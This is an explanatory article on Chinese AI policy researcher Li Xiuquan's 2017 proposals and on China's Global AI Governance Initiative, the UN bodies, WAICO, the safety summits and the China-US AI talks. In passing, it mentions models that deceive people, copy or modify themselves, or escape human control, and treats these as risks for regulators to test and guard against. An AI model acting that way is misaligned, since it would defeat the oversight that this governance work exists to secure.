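# Li Xiuquan on international AI governance and China's Global AI Governance Initiative

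## Who Li Xiuquan is and what Li has said in public

Li Xiuquan (李修全) is a Chinese researcher on artificial intelligence policy. In 2017 Li was an associate research fellow at the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development (中国科学技术发展战略研究院, CASTED), a policy institute with close ties to China's Ministry of Science and Technology. Li's only known contribution on international AI governance is a single paragraph in a signed article from that year. Six years later, on 18 October 2023, President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (the Initiative), a statement of principles for governing AI worldwide. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, in *用人类智慧和国际共识引领人工智能发展*, that representatives of 29 founding members signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. China had proposed this intergovernmental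 body a year earlier.

Governments seek common rules for AI partly because its harms cross borders. Attack software written in one country can run in another, and a company that sells a model worldwide has to answer to regulators with different standards. The official English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes governance as "a common task faced by all countries". Another reason is inequality. According to the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres warned in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI could widen the gap between countries if they do not cooperate. A third reason is competition. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) traces part of China's interest to American limits on chip exports, which began in 2015 with processors for Chinese supercomputing laboratories. Those limits gave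 China a practical aim abroad, to overcome constraints on its development and avoid isolation, so on this reading the argument about rules is also about access to hardware.

Much of the Chinese programme concerns poorer countries, and two terms recur in it. The AI divide is the gap between countries that can build and use advanced AI and those that cannot. Capacity building means helping a country gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions it needs to use and govern AI. According to the UN Secretary-General's report *人工智能能力建设的创新自愿筹资备选方案* (2025), many countries lack the resources and access to design, build or deploy AI, and without deliberate help to build capacity they may end up only consuming technology that others designed, or supplying resources for it. The United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* includes several forms of help among its discussion themes, such as access to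 applications, high-performance computing and the skills to use it, open-source software, open data and open models. More than 1 billion people now use AI chatbots every week, but adoption in the Global South (developing countries) lags far behind the North, according to a UN report cited in Yang's *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide* (2026). On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a China-led resolution on AI capacity building with more than 140 co-sponsors (China Daily, 2024).

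### Post, training and institute

The dated facts about Li's career come from a one-line author note in Li's 2017 article *人工智能应用中的安全、隐私和伦理挑战及应对思考* (roughly, "Security, privacy and ethical challenges in AI applications, and thoughts on a response"). The note lists Li's employer as CASTED and Li's rank as 副研究员 (associate research fellow), which is comparable to associate professor at a university. It doesn't mention degrees or earlier jobs. No dated source yet establishes where Li trained, what post Li has held since 2017, or whether Li wrote a book titled 智能化变革 (roughly, "The Intelligent Transformation").

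Li's scientific training is unconfirmed. The computer science bibliography dblp has a page, *Xiuquan Li*, that lists 18 entries between 2007 and 2025, on subjects including turning points in financial time series, brain signals, digital maps of terrain, the work cycles of excavators and image classification. This range suggests that the page mixes several people whose names have the same spelling in Latin letters. The earliest papers, written with Zhidong Deng between 2007 and 2009, apply machine learning to finance and neuroscience, and they would suit someone who later moved into AI policy. But the page shows no affiliation for any of them, so attributing them to Li is a guess.

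Observers usually describe CASTED as the science ministry's own think tank. Li's article does not state the formal relationship, but its acknowledgement lists two ministry grants that supported the research. One was for drafting a "China AI 2.0" plan, and the other was for studying how major state science projects and engineering programmes take shape. Such work usually involves surveying a technology, comparing what other governments have done about it, and preparing the analysis, and sometimes the draft language, that officials use to write a plan. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, a US government publication, describes the ministry as the coordinator of China's AI development strategies, with a vice premier overseeing how the government carries out its strategic plans. Li was therefore writing from a position close to national strategy-making, though the acknowledgement does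 not specify Li's part in the drafting.

### The 2017 article

Li published the article as sole author, in Chinese, in *Science & Technology Review* (科技导报), issue 15 of 2017. It fills two pages under the column heading 科技建议 ("science and technology recommendations"). Most of it surveys what could go wrong as AI systems spread, and six proposals follow.

Li divides security risks into deliberate misuse and technical failure. The misuse cases include attack software that learns, imitates a system's users and keeps changing its methods to stay inside the system as long as possible. Li adds that someone could steer public opinion by tailoring what each person reads online. Under technical failure, Li lists deep learning models whose workings are hard to explain and driverless cars that hackers could take over. Li also discusses superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intellect, and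 reports the fears of Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Ray Kurzweil. Li leaves open whether such systems will ever exist but argues for thinking ahead, because the threat could emerge suddenly if a technical breakthrough came before people had prepared.

Li's most developed point about privacy is that a system that joins browsing records, chat messages and purchases can reconstruct a person's movements, preferences and habits, even though the records look unrelated one by one. Li also raises the familiar ethical problem of a driverless car that must hit either three pedestrians or one, and asks whether a machine that comes to analyse court cases or diagnose disease better than people do is entitled to make the decisions. Li recalls a foreign chatbot that picked up obscenities and racist remarks within 24 hours of going online, and concludes from this that the users of such machines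 should bear a moral or even legal responsibility like a guardian's.

Five of the six proposals are mainly domestic. Li wants research on more transparent models, new legislation, an ethics code for developers, higher safety standards with product certification, and national supervision of AI products from algorithm design through data collection to use. Li cites a European Parliament committee's May 2016 draft report on civil law rules for robots as an example for the legislation.

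The sixth proposal is Li's only known statement on international governance, and in Chinese it is two sentences long under a short heading. Li argues that because every country faces the rapid development of AI, scientists, governments and international organisations should each have clearly defined responsibilities, and all countries should take an active part in global governance. Li asks for more research on problems that countries have in common, such as robot ethics and safety risks, more exchange on AI law and industry regulation, and internationally unified technical and safety standards. Li does not say how to divide the responsibilities, who would set the standards or what should happen when a government declines to adopt them. The proposal focuses on problems that engineers and regulators share, and does not mention rivalry between states or unequal access to the technology, both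 of which are prominent in later Chinese statements.

The article does not cover most of the later debate. It predates both the Initiative and the AI safety summits, the invitation-based intergovernmental meetings that began in Britain in November 2023, so it contains no view of either. Li writes of "all countries" without singling out developing ones, and does not discuss capacity building or the AI divide. Li does not name the UN, although "international organisations" would naturally include it. Li comes closest to discussing talks between governments in the call for exchange on law and regulation, which could equally describe meetings of experts.

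No later article, interview or quotation by Li on any of these matters has been found, but Li may have commented on them. Chinese newspapers regularly quote policy researchers, and the archives of *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报), *People's Daily* (人民日报), *Guangming Daily* (光明日报), Xinhua (新华社) and *China Daily*, along with conference programmes, have not yet been thoroughly searched for the name 李修全.

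### Reading a government researcher

A researcher at a state institute may speak as a scholar with a personal opinion, as an adviser, or as someone explaining a policy the leadership has already settled. The words can be much the same in each case, so a reader has to tell which role it is from the occasion.

Institutes sometimes state in print that a publication gives a scholar's own views. *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by Lu, Tian and colleagues from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, carries a notice that the views are the author's and need not reflect the institution's position. Such a notice protects the institution, but it is weaker evidence of how freely the authors wrote.

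The most formal setting for expert advice to the state is a lecture to officials. Tan Tieniu, a professor of computer vision and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave one on AI to the Standing Committee of China's legislature. The English translation, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018), opens with the central place that Xi has given to innovation. An expert who begins that way is following the conventions of such lectures, so the opening is weak evidence of what the expert privately thinks.

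The ministry has its own speakers for official positions. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported that Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, addressed the opening plenary of the first safety summit, at Bletchley Park. A CASTED researcher has no comparable authority to state China's position unless the government grants it for the occasion.

Li's 2017 article ran in a column for recommendations, and in it Li urges the state to build a system of supervision. Its content is very close to that of the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued on 20 July 2017. The plan also calls for an open and transparent system of supervision over algorithm design, product development and application. Its sentence on global governance likewise calls for active participation, research on problems that countries share and deeper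 cooperation on AI law. The overlap is unsurprising given the ministry grant for plan drafting. Li may have helped to shape the language or may have taken it from drafts in circulation, but the two texts alone don't show which. The plan's sentence on global governance doesn't include Li's division of responsibilities among scientists, governments and international organisations, so that idea is more likely to be Li's own than anything else in the paragraph.

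Accounts differ on how much room such researchers have to disagree. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* describes party guidance as permeating academia and private industry. Qiao-Franco and van Beek accept that the national government has influence but call Chinese AI policymaking highly contested, with many actors involved. Both accounts can be right if the party sets the goals and experts argue over the means, and the history of China's proposed AI law is consistent with that. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law. In March 2024 the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released an expert draft of what a law might contain, but by April 2025, when Qiao-Franco and van Beek published, the law itself had become a lower priority than economic problems. An expert at a state institute can therefore publish a detailed proposal that is not government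 policy.

Agreement between experts and officials is harder to interpret, because either group could have influenced the other. Qiao-Franco and van Beek report that many Chinese experts advise finding partners in the Global South because the West has proved unwilling, and that China has advocated equal participation in AI governance since about 2019.

Newspaper quotations need the most care because editors choose what to print. In 2025 the engineer Yang Shanlin gave an interview to *Science and Technology Daily*. China Daily's *Cultivate talent for new progress in AI technology* (2025) then ran excerpts in English, with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's, so the English version reflects the choices of two sets of editors. Reporters can also select whom to interview. For an article with a headline about experts praising Beijing's role, such as Yang (2026), a reporter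 has reason to look for experts who will praise it. If Li is quoted praising the Initiative in such an article, the quotation will be weak evidence of what Li thinks. A criticism, or a proposal missing from the official text, would be much stronger evidence.

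## The Global AI Governance Initiative and help for developing countries

Xi presented the Initiative in a keynote speech to the third Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme, most of them developing countries. The law firm Akin Gump summarises the Initiative under the themes of development, security and governance. The text lists eleven proposals without headings, and several of them fit more than one theme.

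### Development

The central clause on development gives all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", equal rights to develop and use AI. In Chinese diplomacy, "social system" usually refers to differences such as those between one-party states and multiparty democracies, so a government's politics would not be grounds for excluding it. The right protects a country against interference but does not oblige anyone to supply the chips, electricity or engineers a poor country needs to exercise it. China addresses that shortage in a separate proposal on assistance.

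On the basis of the equal right, China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development. It also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but the American chip limits that Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe are an obvious target of the second objection.

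*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) describes arrangements from the following year that fit the first objection. According to its summary, one US Senate bill would direct American officials to seek coalitions with "like-minded" countries on common AI standards. Members would have to maintain research security and protect intellectual property, which gives the United States a reason to choose partners carefully. The United States and Britain were also among the states that agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, which China had not joined. Such a group is "exclusive" in China's sense if it exists to hold outsiders back rather than to protect its members, but the Initiative provides no test for deciding which purpose a group serves.

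China also calls for sharing AI knowledge and making the technology public "under open-source terms", which usually means that anyone may download, run and change it. This may be the document's most useful proposal for countries that cannot afford to train a large model.

The text mentions climate change and biodiversity as problems that AI could help solve, but it doesn't mention jobs, a subject Chinese experts have raised. Ma reported in *AI全球治理的机遇与挑战* that Professor Lü Benfu warned, at a seminar on what China's AI experience could offer the Global South, that AI may worsen poverty and pressure on employment. Lü cited research suggesting that AI is the first technology to eliminate more jobs than it creates. For a country with a large young workforce, that risk could matter as much as access to the technology.

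### Security

The Chinese and English versions of the initiative differ on sovereignty. In the English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, anyone providing AI products to another country should respect its sovereignty and "strictly abide by" its laws. The Chinese original adds a duty to accept the jurisdiction of that country's law (接受他国法律管辖). The omission matters because a company can claim to obey a law while refusing to answer to the authorities that enforce it. Under the Chinese wording, a Chinese company that sells a chatbot in Brazil should submit to Brazilian regulators and courts.

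The same proposal rejects the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' internal affairs and social systems. The Chinese version is narrower than the English. It opposes exploiting an advantage in AI technology (技术优势) for these purposes, which directs the complaint at countries that are ahead in AI. The clause would cover a covert propaganda campaign, but because the text does not define interference, a government could also try to invoke it against a foreign chatbot whose political answers it dislikes.

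China asks all countries, "especially major countries", to take a prudent and responsible attitude toward military AI. This request does not rule out any weapon or limit how armed forces may use one.

The clause on risk testing proposes "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with AI managed differently according to its tier and category. In such a system, a translation tool might need little checking, while a model that could help someone make a weapon would need a great deal. The Initiative does not define the levels, appoint the testers or specify what happens to a system that fails.

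Governments can therefore agree to the clause and still test for different things. Wasil and Durgin quote a Chinese technical standard for generative AI that lists content that violates "core Socialist values" as one of the main security risks. It requires providers to suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. It also calls for caution with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. American and Chinese regulators could share tests for those abilities much more easily than tests for political content.

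China asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and to make systems more explainable and predictable. Control can mean that people are able to stop a system that acts against their wishes. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Zheng Nanning, an AI expert who had briefed the Politburo, warned that people could lose control of systems that repeatedly improve themselves, according to *Special Edition*, a recap of the event by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI.

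Control can also mean that people keep making their own judgements while machines do more of the work. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's speech at the 2026 conference, one contributor finds signs of both meanings. Xi distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which may reflect worry about flaws in the models themselves. A day earlier, an essay in the party's leading theory journal had included human judgement and power in the idea of control. The Initiative's phrase can mean either, and the two meanings call for different policies. Shutdown tests would help keep the models themselves under control, but preserving human judgement might require limits on letting machines make decisions in courts or schools.

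### Governance

China wants countries to make decisions by consensus, move gradually and share good practice, "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". This makes it easy for governments to join but also gives any of them a reason to decline a common rule. *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), a commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, supports the Chinese approach but warns that governance cannot succeed if every country writes an entirely separate rulebook. The Initiative does not specify how much national rules can differ.

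The last proposal is to give developing countries greater "representation and voice" and to ensure equal rights, opportunities and rules. It also includes international cooperation and assistance to close the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it, and support for discussing a new institution within the UN. Equal rules are an unusual request on behalf of poorer states, which have often sought lighter duties than rich ones in trade and climate agreements. Under equal rules, a country whose ministry has a handful of specialists would have the same obligations as the United States or China, and would depend heavily on the assistance to meet them.

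Wasil and Durgin also attribute to the Initiative a sentence that begins "AI must be fair" and ends with a promise that no country should be left behind. The official English text supports the general idea but does not contain this sentence, so the wording should not serve as evidence of what China promised.

### Li's 2017 proposals beside the Initiative

Li is not known to have commented on the Initiative or on capacity building, so the only possible comparison is between Li's 2017 proposals and the text that China adopted six years later.

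Much of Li's safety agenda has a counterpart in the Initiative, including the requests on transparency, legislation, ethics and supervision. These proposals were common, so the overlap does not show that Li influenced the later text.

The two texts differ most on standards. Li wanted internationally unified technical and safety standards. China asks for standards "based on broad consensus" and expects national practices to keep differing, as the Initiative's governance clause shows. A country could keep its own approval rules for driverless cars and still satisfy the Initiative, but Li's proposal would require it to adopt common ones. Li also wanted manufacturers to have their products certified. The Initiative includes testing but no certificate that one country could issue and another accept.

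Li's article has no counterpart to the Initiative's clauses on sovereignty, exclusive groups, supply chains and assistance. The article was about safety, privacy and ethics, so the absence of these topics does not indicate that Li disagrees with the clauses.

### From principles to training places

China's first large diplomatic success after the Initiative was the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI capacity building, which nearly three-quarters of the UN's 193 member states co-sponsored. This is strong evidence that governments wanted the subject on the UN's agenda, but weaker evidence that they supported the rest of the Initiative. A state could back help with skills and infrastructure while rejecting China's views on sovereignty or export restrictions. The resolution also created no legal duty to pay for anything.

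The Global AI Governance Action Plan came a year later, in July 2025, at the World AI Conference. It was meant to move from principles towards measures. *Special Edition* found detailed safety proposals in it but described its implementation as unclear. The recap also called the details and timetable of China's proposed cooperation organisation vague. Within a year, governments had signed the organisation's founding agreement.

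Domestic policy began to use the same language in August 2025, when the State Council issued guidance on spreading AI through the economy. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University, the guidance describes AI as an international public good and calls for an open system of capacity building. The center argues that China's initiatives have increased international consensus. The 2024 resolution supports that claim for capacity building, but wide agreement on the aim does not show that poorer countries have received much help.

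Xi promised more concrete help on 17 July 2026, when he spoke in person at the Shanghai conference for the first time. KrASIA reported that China would provide developing countries with 5,000 AI training opportunities over five years. Xi also called for more cooperation among those countries to close the technology gap. According to KrASIA, Beijing regards AI as a strategic technology critical to China's self-reliance.

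The pledge comes to 1,000 places a year. If China divided them evenly among the roughly 130 developing countries in the UN's Group of 77, each would get about 38 over the whole period, or fewer than eight a year. Even that could help a small government, where a few trained officials might write the first rules for buying AI systems or check a supplier's claims. The pledge's value depends largely on the kind of training offered, since a two-week seminar and a master's degree would each count as one "opportunity".

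The Secretary-General's 2025 report on funding described a need for the means to design, build and deploy AI, and training would meet only part of that need. An engineer who returns to a country without affordable computing power, reliable electricity or usable data in local languages may be able to do little more than operate a foreign system, or may leave for a job abroad. Training places would do more for a country's independence if they came with computing time, data and money to keep graduates employed.

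### Whether the principles bind anyone

The Initiative creates no legal obligations. China introduces the eleven proposals with "we would like to suggest", and their English version uses "must" only once, for the principle of developing AI for good. The Initiative sets no deadlines, requires no progress reports and gives no body the power to check compliance. China (2025) sent the text to a UN commission two years after announcing the Initiative, as a contribution on science and technology in the age of AI. Repeating the text shows that China's position is stable, but gives other governments no information about how China or anyone else has carried it out.

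Jiang (2025), a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, criticises this style of governance in *分布式 AI治理* ("Distributed AI governance"), observing that governments and high-level meetings keep announcing consensus while practical results come slowly and remain limited. Jiang attributes this to gaps in knowledge and incentives rather than bad faith. Regulators understand particular uses of AI far less well than the organisations involved, and companies have much stronger incentives to develop technology than officials have to govern it. Jiang would therefore rely more on smaller communities of organisations that accept common rules and use technical means to verify that members follow them. Reputation and market pressure would give companies reasons to join, while the state would still deal with AI behaviour that causes serious safety or ethical problems.

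Companies' record on voluntary promises gives some reason to doubt that reputation is enough. AI companies from several countries made safety commitments at the 2024 safety summit in Seoul. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled theirs, although it also called compliance patchy worldwide. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, was not among the Chinese developers that renewed a separate set of domestic commitments that year. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory did publish a strategy for reducing risks and results from its own tests of advanced models. So some Chinese institutions act on the Initiative's safety clauses, but the Initiative gives other countries no way to make the rest do so.

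Critics can add that the principles suit China. A ban on "unilateral coercive measures" would help Chinese companies obtain advanced chips. Respect for different social systems protects the Chinese government from outside pressure over censorship, and a larger voice for developing countries would strengthen states that are often willing to work with Beijing.

Supporters reply that a principle can serve China and still benefit others. Tsinghua CISS describes the Initiative as the "normative foundation" for China's later proposals. On that view, it was meant to set a direction before institutions existed. Poorer countries have their own reasons to want open models and a reliable supply of chips. Their interests overlap a great deal with China's while the United States controls much of the hardware.

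The reply defends the clauses convincingly, but a government's commitment is easier to judge when a principle goes against its interests. Accepting foreign jurisdiction would expose Chinese companies to investigations and penalties abroad. The English version, which most foreign officials will read, omits that duty. China could answer some of its critics by restoring it there and then supporting a foreign regulator that enforced its own law against a Chinese supplier.

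### Open technology and the draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, computing clusters and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. DigiChina had already noted media reports from the summer that access to Chinese open models might be limited. The proposed controls may be inconsistent with China's position in 2023, when it called on the world to share AI knowledge and opposed barriers to other countries' development.

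The draft conflicts with the Initiative less than AsiaOne's headline, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, suggests. The article reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Exporters of other open-source technology would get a simpler licensing procedure, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The Initiative calls for joint action against misuse by terrorists and criminal groups, so some restriction is compatible with it.

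But the exemption for public technology only covers models that companies have already released. A restricted model that a company wants to release next year may need a licence first. Even a simple licence requirement would let the government refuse a release, or delay it until the model is no longer among the best. Countries that build their plans on Chinese open models would then depend on later decisions in Beijing as well as on the companies' generosity.

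Continued access through apps and programming interfaces only partly makes up for this. A hospital or ministry that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers can adapt it to a local language, keep sensitive records within the country and go on using it if relations with the supplier break down. A service that runs on the supplier's computers can be cheaper and needs less local expertise, but the supplier can raise its price or withdraw it. The draft covers the overseas deployment of restricted models, the form of access that would do most to build a country's own capacity.

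American companies dispute China's claim to generosity on other grounds. Chan (2026) reported that Anthropic and other American developers accuse Chinese companies of illicit distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. Beijing calls the accusation groundless. The Initiative condemns the theft of personal information but does not mention intellectual property, so it offers no principle for settling the dispute. A free model is useful to someone in a poorer country whatever its origin, but the dispute could lead to restrictions that cut off later versions.

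China's best defence of the draft is that controls applied evenly to dangerous technology differ from measures meant to keep a particular country behind. The United States also cites security for its chip limits, so a stated purpose is not enough to tell the two apart. Licensing decisions would be better evidence. Refusing a model to every buyer because it could help make weapons would fit the Initiative, but supplying the same model only to friendly governments would be what the Initiative opposes. Evidence may come before the list is final, because exporters of the listed technologies must already register in advance, as ChinaTalk explained in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

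## Where international AI rules should be made: the United Nations, the safety summits and talks between governments

Li has no known comments on the UN's role in AI governance, the safety summits or talks between China and other governments. But the unified standards Li proposed in 2017 would need some kind of forum, and someone would have to invite the governments and decide whether companies may attend.

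China's government works through the UN, summits and bilateral talks at the same time, and evidently sees them as compatible. On 28 September 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun stressed the UN's central role and, in the same answer, said China was willing to continue its AI dialogue with the United States, Xinhua reported. The three routes suit different tasks, and each has a record of several years.

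### The United Nations

The UN's main advantage is that every state already belongs to it. A country with no AI industry can still suffer an AI-assisted attack on its hospitals, or buy a foreign system that works badly in its languages. In the General Assembly, such a country has the same vote as the countries that build AI models.

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who attended the Bletchley summit, made a similar argument soon afterwards. In *首届AI峰会落幕*, a report for the Chinese-language *Global Times*, Cui and Chen (2023) quote Zeng as accepting that the summit was not only for the West. But Zeng thought only the UN was really suitable for the broadest and most inclusive kind of governance.

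The General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. It encourages governments to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI and to help developing countries benefit. The United States then co-sponsored China's July resolution on capacity building. Neither resolution is binding, and both leave out military uses of AI, which made agreement much easier.

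In August 2025 the Assembly created two permanent bodies, again without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Each year they review the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. They present their findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the UN Global Dialogue), a meeting open to all member states, where companies and researchers can also take part. Starting from a common assessment is meant to help governments argue less about the facts.

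American support did not last. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the Panel's members by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The UN can therefore set up institutions over American objections. But the Panel needs evidence about the most advanced models. American companies hold much of that evidence, and the Assembly's vote doesn't oblige them to share it.

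The Panel's first report and the Dialogue's first meeting both came in July 2026, less than a year after the resolution. That is fast for the UN, and it weakens the common complaint that the organisation is too slow for this technology. The complaint that it lacks power is harder to answer, because the Panel may not prescribe policy and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion that cannot adopt binding rules. Liang Huaixin, a scholar at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Cui and Chen in 2023 that governments were still forming initiatives and lacked binding rules that all sides accepted, which remains true of the UN's work three years later.

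The unified technical standards that Li wanted would probably come from specialist bodies in any case. Engineers negotiate many such standards at the International Organization for Standardization and similar bodies. In 2017 it set up a joint committee on AI with the International Electrotechnical Commission. The UN could help by persuading governments to use the resulting standards and by paying for engineers from poorer countries to attend the negotiations.

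### Whether WAICO supports the UN or competes with it

The Initiative backed discussion of a new AI institution within the UN framework. China later founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has its own agreement and members. Critics can reasonably ask whether WAICO will carry out work the UN has called for or draw governments away from it.

*Global cooperation key to regulating AI*, a commentary on the website of Shanghai's information office, says China's 2025 Action Plan proposed that a UN-led organisation coordinate AI development and regulation. Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* reports that China also proposed WAICO at the conference where it released the plan. If the commentary's description is accurate, China was asking for UN leadership while preparing its own organisation.

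The two aims are compatible if WAICO concentrates on practical help. The General Assembly can call for capacity building but has little money for it, which is why the Secretary-General was looking for voluntary funding in 2025. An organisation with a budget and a willing host could run courses, share computing power and help ministries write their first AI rules. Many international organisations work outside the UN's structure and still cooperate closely with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has a relationship agreement with the UN and reports to the General Assembly every year.

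WAICO would be more of a competitor if it began to write technical or safety rules. Its members might adopt one set of tests while other countries followed another, and small ministries would have to choose which meetings to attend. As host, China also has influence over WAICO that no single country has over the General Assembly. It could shape the staff, the agenda and the technology trainees learn to use, and officials trained on Chinese models are more likely to buy them later.

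In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), an essay for *Foreign Policy*, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, writes that some US policy circles have interpreted WAICO as China's response to Pax Silica. Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI. Both groups give their leading power a circle of friendly states, but Pax Silica is mainly about securing hardware among partners, whereas China presents WAICO as a source of help for countries that have little hardware.

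WAICO's membership is a weak guide so far. Nearly five times as many states co-sponsored China's 2024 resolution as signed WAICO's founding agreement. The gap might reflect distrust of a China-based body, but joining an organisation also takes more legal work than co-sponsoring a resolution, and may cost money. It will be more telling whether WAICO admits countries on poor terms with Beijing, and whether it uses the UN Scientific Panel's findings when they are inconvenient for Chinese companies.

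### The safety summits

A summit can bring together the governments and companies that control the most capable systems without waiting for all 193 UN member states. The host can invite chief executives as well as ministers, which matters because companies know things about their models that governments don't. If a dozen developers agreed to test for the same dangerous abilities, the agreement would cover most of the world's leading models even if most countries took no part.

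The Bletchley summit came close to that model in November 2023. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union attended, along with executives from companies such as OpenAI and Google. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and several non-governmental Chinese institutions took part, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. The declaration recognises that advanced AI could cause serious harm through deliberate misuse or failures of control. Henshall (2023), in *AI Safety Summit Puts U.S.-China Relations in the Spotlight*, considered China's involvement significant but found that questions remained about its cooperation with the United States.

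There was reason for the doubt, because China joined the general statement about risk but was not among the smaller group of governments that agreed on the second day to work with companies on testing new models. That arrangement would have given governments a closer look at the models.

The Chinese delegation urged more representation for developing countries, Xinhua reported from the opening day. Zeng thought the next summit would be better with 40 or more countries, and wanted organisers to have the courage to listen to more varied voices.

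Later hosts included more participants but gave safety a smaller part of the programme. At Seoul in May 2024, the main safety result was a set of voluntary commitments by companies. China attended the ministers' session but did not sign their statement. France renamed its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave much of it to investment, jobs and public benefit. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, France and India, supported the Paris declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain did not sign it. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

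China used the Paris meeting to introduce a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association there, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence a pivotal moment for the governance of advanced AI in China, but expect substantial difficulties at home and growing tension abroad. The association at least gives foreign institutes an organization to invite when they want a Chinese partner.

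India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in a developing country. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, and this time the United States, Britain and China were all among them. The text was voluntary and dealt largely with access to AI and its benefits.

The changing list of signatories suggests that the summits face a trade-off between breadth and substance. The New Delhi summit was the larger meeting Zeng wanted, and it gave developing countries the attention that China's delegation had requested at Bletchley. But the summits' original advantage was a small group with the power to change how companies build and test models. A summit of 80 countries begins to resemble the UN but lacks its permanent staff and its claim to represent everyone.

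### Talks between governments

Two governments can discuss matters that neither would raise in front of 80 others, such as military AI or a dangerous fault in a model already in use. Fewer people also have to agree. However, the first China-US talks on AI produced little.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised what they saw as China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The meeting produced no joint statement, but six months later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Although the agreement included no means of verification, it addressed the kind of military question that the UN resolutions had left out.

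The governments then held no official AI talks for more than two years, until Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume them. The first meeting took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That round also covered tariff reductions and new councils on trade and investment. Putting AI on the trade agenda gave the talks senior attention and a regular forum. It also creates a risk that one side will bargain over safety to get lower tariffs or easier access to chips, or that a trade dispute will stop the safety talks too.

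Accounts differ on what the two presidents achieved later that month. In *Before the first AI crisis*, an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted that the Washington summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. A day later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. Both reports can be accurate, because governments can announce a shared understanding without signing anything.

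Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the channel to let either side send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But as of 17 November, with the November round approaching, public statements did not identify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also hard to decide how serious an incident must be to require an alert. With a low threshold, officials will receive so many reports that they may miss an urgent one, but with a high one, a company may spend days deciding whether its problem qualifies while an agent spreads through foreign networks.

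A government also has to be willing to use the line. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Xiao recommends first naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, then building a fuller crisis system as the dialogue matures. That seems sensible, since officials who know one another are more likely to answer a call.

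China also talks to governments with which it has fewer disputes over technology. It held an AI dialogue with Britain in May 2025, three months after Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration that China supported. Their disagreement over a public text evidently didn't stop them from talking in private. Britain has one of the strongest government teams for testing advanced models, so it can offer technical experience as well as diplomacy. But it can't speak for American companies or change American export controls.

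### Talks between experts

Track 2 dialogue brings together experts and former officials who have no authority to negotiate for their governments. Participants can suggest an idea and drop it if the other side objects, without causing a diplomatic incident. The dialogue can also continue when official talks stop.

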